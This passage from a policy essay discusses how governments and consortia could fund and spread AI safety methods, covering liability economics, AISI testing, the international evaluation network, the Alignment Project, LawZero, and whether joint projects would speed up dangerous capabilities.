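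The weakest-link formula also exaggerates the problem for everyday harms. If nine of ten equally popular chatbots stop giving dangerous medical advice, most patients are safer. But a person who wants to make a virus needs only one model that will help. A consortium should judge its success at preventing everyday harms by how many people use the safer systems, and at preventing catastrophic misuse by whether any capable developer has been left out.

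### What would make companies adopt a method

A safety method might cost a company $20 million in computing and delay. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The expected saving is 0.8 per cent of $5 billion, or $40 million a year, so the method is well worth using. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it saves just $4 million and has no financial reason to adopt the method.

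Stricter liability would change this. If the company had to pay for three-quarters of the damage, its expected saving would be $30 million, enough to cover the method's cost. But a victim may be unable to prove which model caused the harm, and a court cannot collect more than the company owns. Liability is therefore likely to work better for frequent, traceable harms than for a catastrophe.

Regulation can reach companies that liability does not deter. Much of the testing now depends on companies' goodwill, because AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and companies do not have to act on what testers find. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI had been unable to properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards when OpenAI released the model. AISI does not want to set compulsory rules itself, and in *Towards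 technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it proposes to work with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards.

Starting with voluntary practices makes some sense, because regulators do not yet know which methods will last. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. AISI had just advised that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. A law that required today's best method could leave companies using it after researchers had found a better one. It would be safer to require companies to pass independent tests and let them choose their methods.

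Governments can also promote safety standards through their purchasing rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set standards for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. An AI developer that wanted to sell to a power grid or a hospital system would then have to satisfy a certified tester. Purchasing rules do not need a treaty, and several governments could adopt the same ones. They have little effect on developers that do not sell to governments, or on anyone who gives a model away.

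Safety methods spread most easily when they also improve the product. If the $20 million method also prevented mistakes that cost the company $17 million a year in lost customers, it would be worth adopting without any law. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, has spread to several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States. They probably adopted it because it saved them effort, which is also why farmers adopted good seed. A consortium could improve its chances by releasing a method as working software and measuring how much it slows a model down. Companies would still need outside pressure to adopt methods that only add to their costs.

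### What public and non-profit bodies already do

The existing international network of AI institutes is much looser than CGIAR. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

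The network's new name describes its work fairly accurately. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), its first joint guidance, came out about 20 months after the network started and covers automated testing of language models. It explains how to choose a test, make results comparable, find out what a model can do at its best, and keep useful records. Agreeing on how to measure something is valuable because governments could otherwise dispute every result, but the network does not run a common research programme.

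China is not a member of the network, and its members have their own interests. In February 2026 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST 2026). It has little money to do so. MINT Research's *Regulation and State Capacity* (2026) cites reporting that the center operates on about $15 million, and adds that its director resigned after three months. AISI is stronger, with more than 100 technical staff, and its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and joint tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Two governments can do this more easily than ten, and others could join later.

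The Alignment Project is closer to a research consortium. This AISI-led fund pays for work on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The average grant was about £450,000. One team of economists is studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

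The fund's backers include government bodies, charities and some of the companies that would have to use the results, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Canada gave $1 million (Government of Canada 2025). Company money may help adoption, because a firm that has paid for research is more likely to read it. But company money also gives the fund a reason to avoid research that would embarrass its donors, so independent scientists should choose the projects.

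Like CGIAR, the project has trouble committing funding for long periods. In February 2026 AISI expected to open a second round that summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI plans other academic grants. A university cannot build a permanent team around a single grant of at most £1 million.

LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, comes closest to a jointly funded safety laboratory. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system with no memory or goals of its own. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi 2025) reports that it had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero 2026), roughly six times as much. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing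 from Canada and Germany* (Soltys 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. Each government therefore gets some of the work done in its own country, as members of the European Space Agency do.

One of LawZero's main results so far is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a paper with a mathematical framework for arguing that such an AI would be safe. The framework is not software that companies can deploy, and a proof about an ideal design may not hold for the version that engineers build. But LawZero also intends Scientist AI to check other models, as The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* explains. If this works, a company could add the checker to its existing model instead of replacing it. The company would then have to decide whether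 the extra safety was worth the extra computing for every answer.

### Whether a joint project would speed up dangerous AI

Safety research can make AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and that method also made chatbots good enough to sell. The same thing could happen on a larger scale now that companies use AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter in which AISI told Burnham there was evidence that this use of AI was accelerating development. A method that makes a model a more reliable research assistant will speed up whatever research the model's owner gives it, including research on stronger models.

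Faster progress would leave governments and safety researchers less time to prepare. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, think that unless countries agree to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" (quoted in Rendall et al.). If they are right, bringing a dangerous ability forward by even a few months could matter a great deal.

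The usual reply is that the order of discoveries matters more than their speed. Differential development means advancing protective technology faster than the dangers it protects against. If a dangerous ability will arrive in C months and developers will have adequate safeguards in use in S months, the safety margin is C − S months. A project that brings the ability forward by c months and the safeguards forward by s months changes the margin by s − c.

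The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Case | Ability arrives (C) | Safeguards in use (S) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint project | Month 48 | Month 60 | 12 months too late |
| Safety laboratory | Month 47 | Month 45 | 2 months early |
| Safety laboratory, but companies adopt its work six months later | Month 47 | Month 51 | 4 months too late |
| Merged frontier project | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months too late |

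The merged project produces safeguards sooner than the safety laboratory does, but it leaves a period of danger because it speeds up the AI ability even more. Slow adoption can also cancel the safety laboratory's advantage, so getting companies to use a method may matter as much as discovering it.

Supporters of a merged project can answer that it would not have to build the dangerous ability as soon as it could. With no close rival, it could wait six months for the safeguards, as Brundage hopes. But if the project left out China, or an outside company was only three months behind, its members would be under pressure to go ahead without them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to build superhuman AI would encourage countries to cut corners on safety. A powerful project run by one group of allies could look to everyone else like an attempt to win that race.

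The worry is much weaker for a laboratory that does only safety research. AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so a few hundred million would barely change how fast capabilities advance. The same money could make a large difference to public safety research, where budgets are small. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the largest charitable funder in the field spent about $12 million on such technical research in the year before the Alignment Project launched. The project's first £15 million was more than that, though this comparison leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams. The laboratory could reduce the remaining risk by favouring tests, monitoring and accident records over training methods that make models generally more useful.

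### National limits on sharing

Governments may restrict what a consortium can share or use, whatever its own rules allow. The White House asked companies to hold models back from AISI, even though AISI belongs to a close ally and is in the same network as the US institute. A joint laboratory that included rivals would probably face stricter limits. If a member's government required researchers to get a licence before sending an unpublished model or method abroad, the laboratory might wait months for work that its members had already paid for.

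Governments may also object to using models from other countries. If a consortium made Kimi K3.1 Pro safer, some members might not let their public bodies use it because it is Chinese. The consortium could adapt an American model as well, but it would pay for much of the work twice. A ban based on country of origin would also exclude models that independent testers had examined thoroughly.

AI researchers have no equivalent of the treaty that helps crop breeders exchange seeds between countries that distrust each other. Until they do, a consortium would be wise to put most of its effort into tests and tools that work on any model. An American institute and a Chinese one could then run the same test on their own computers and compare the results without sharing their models.
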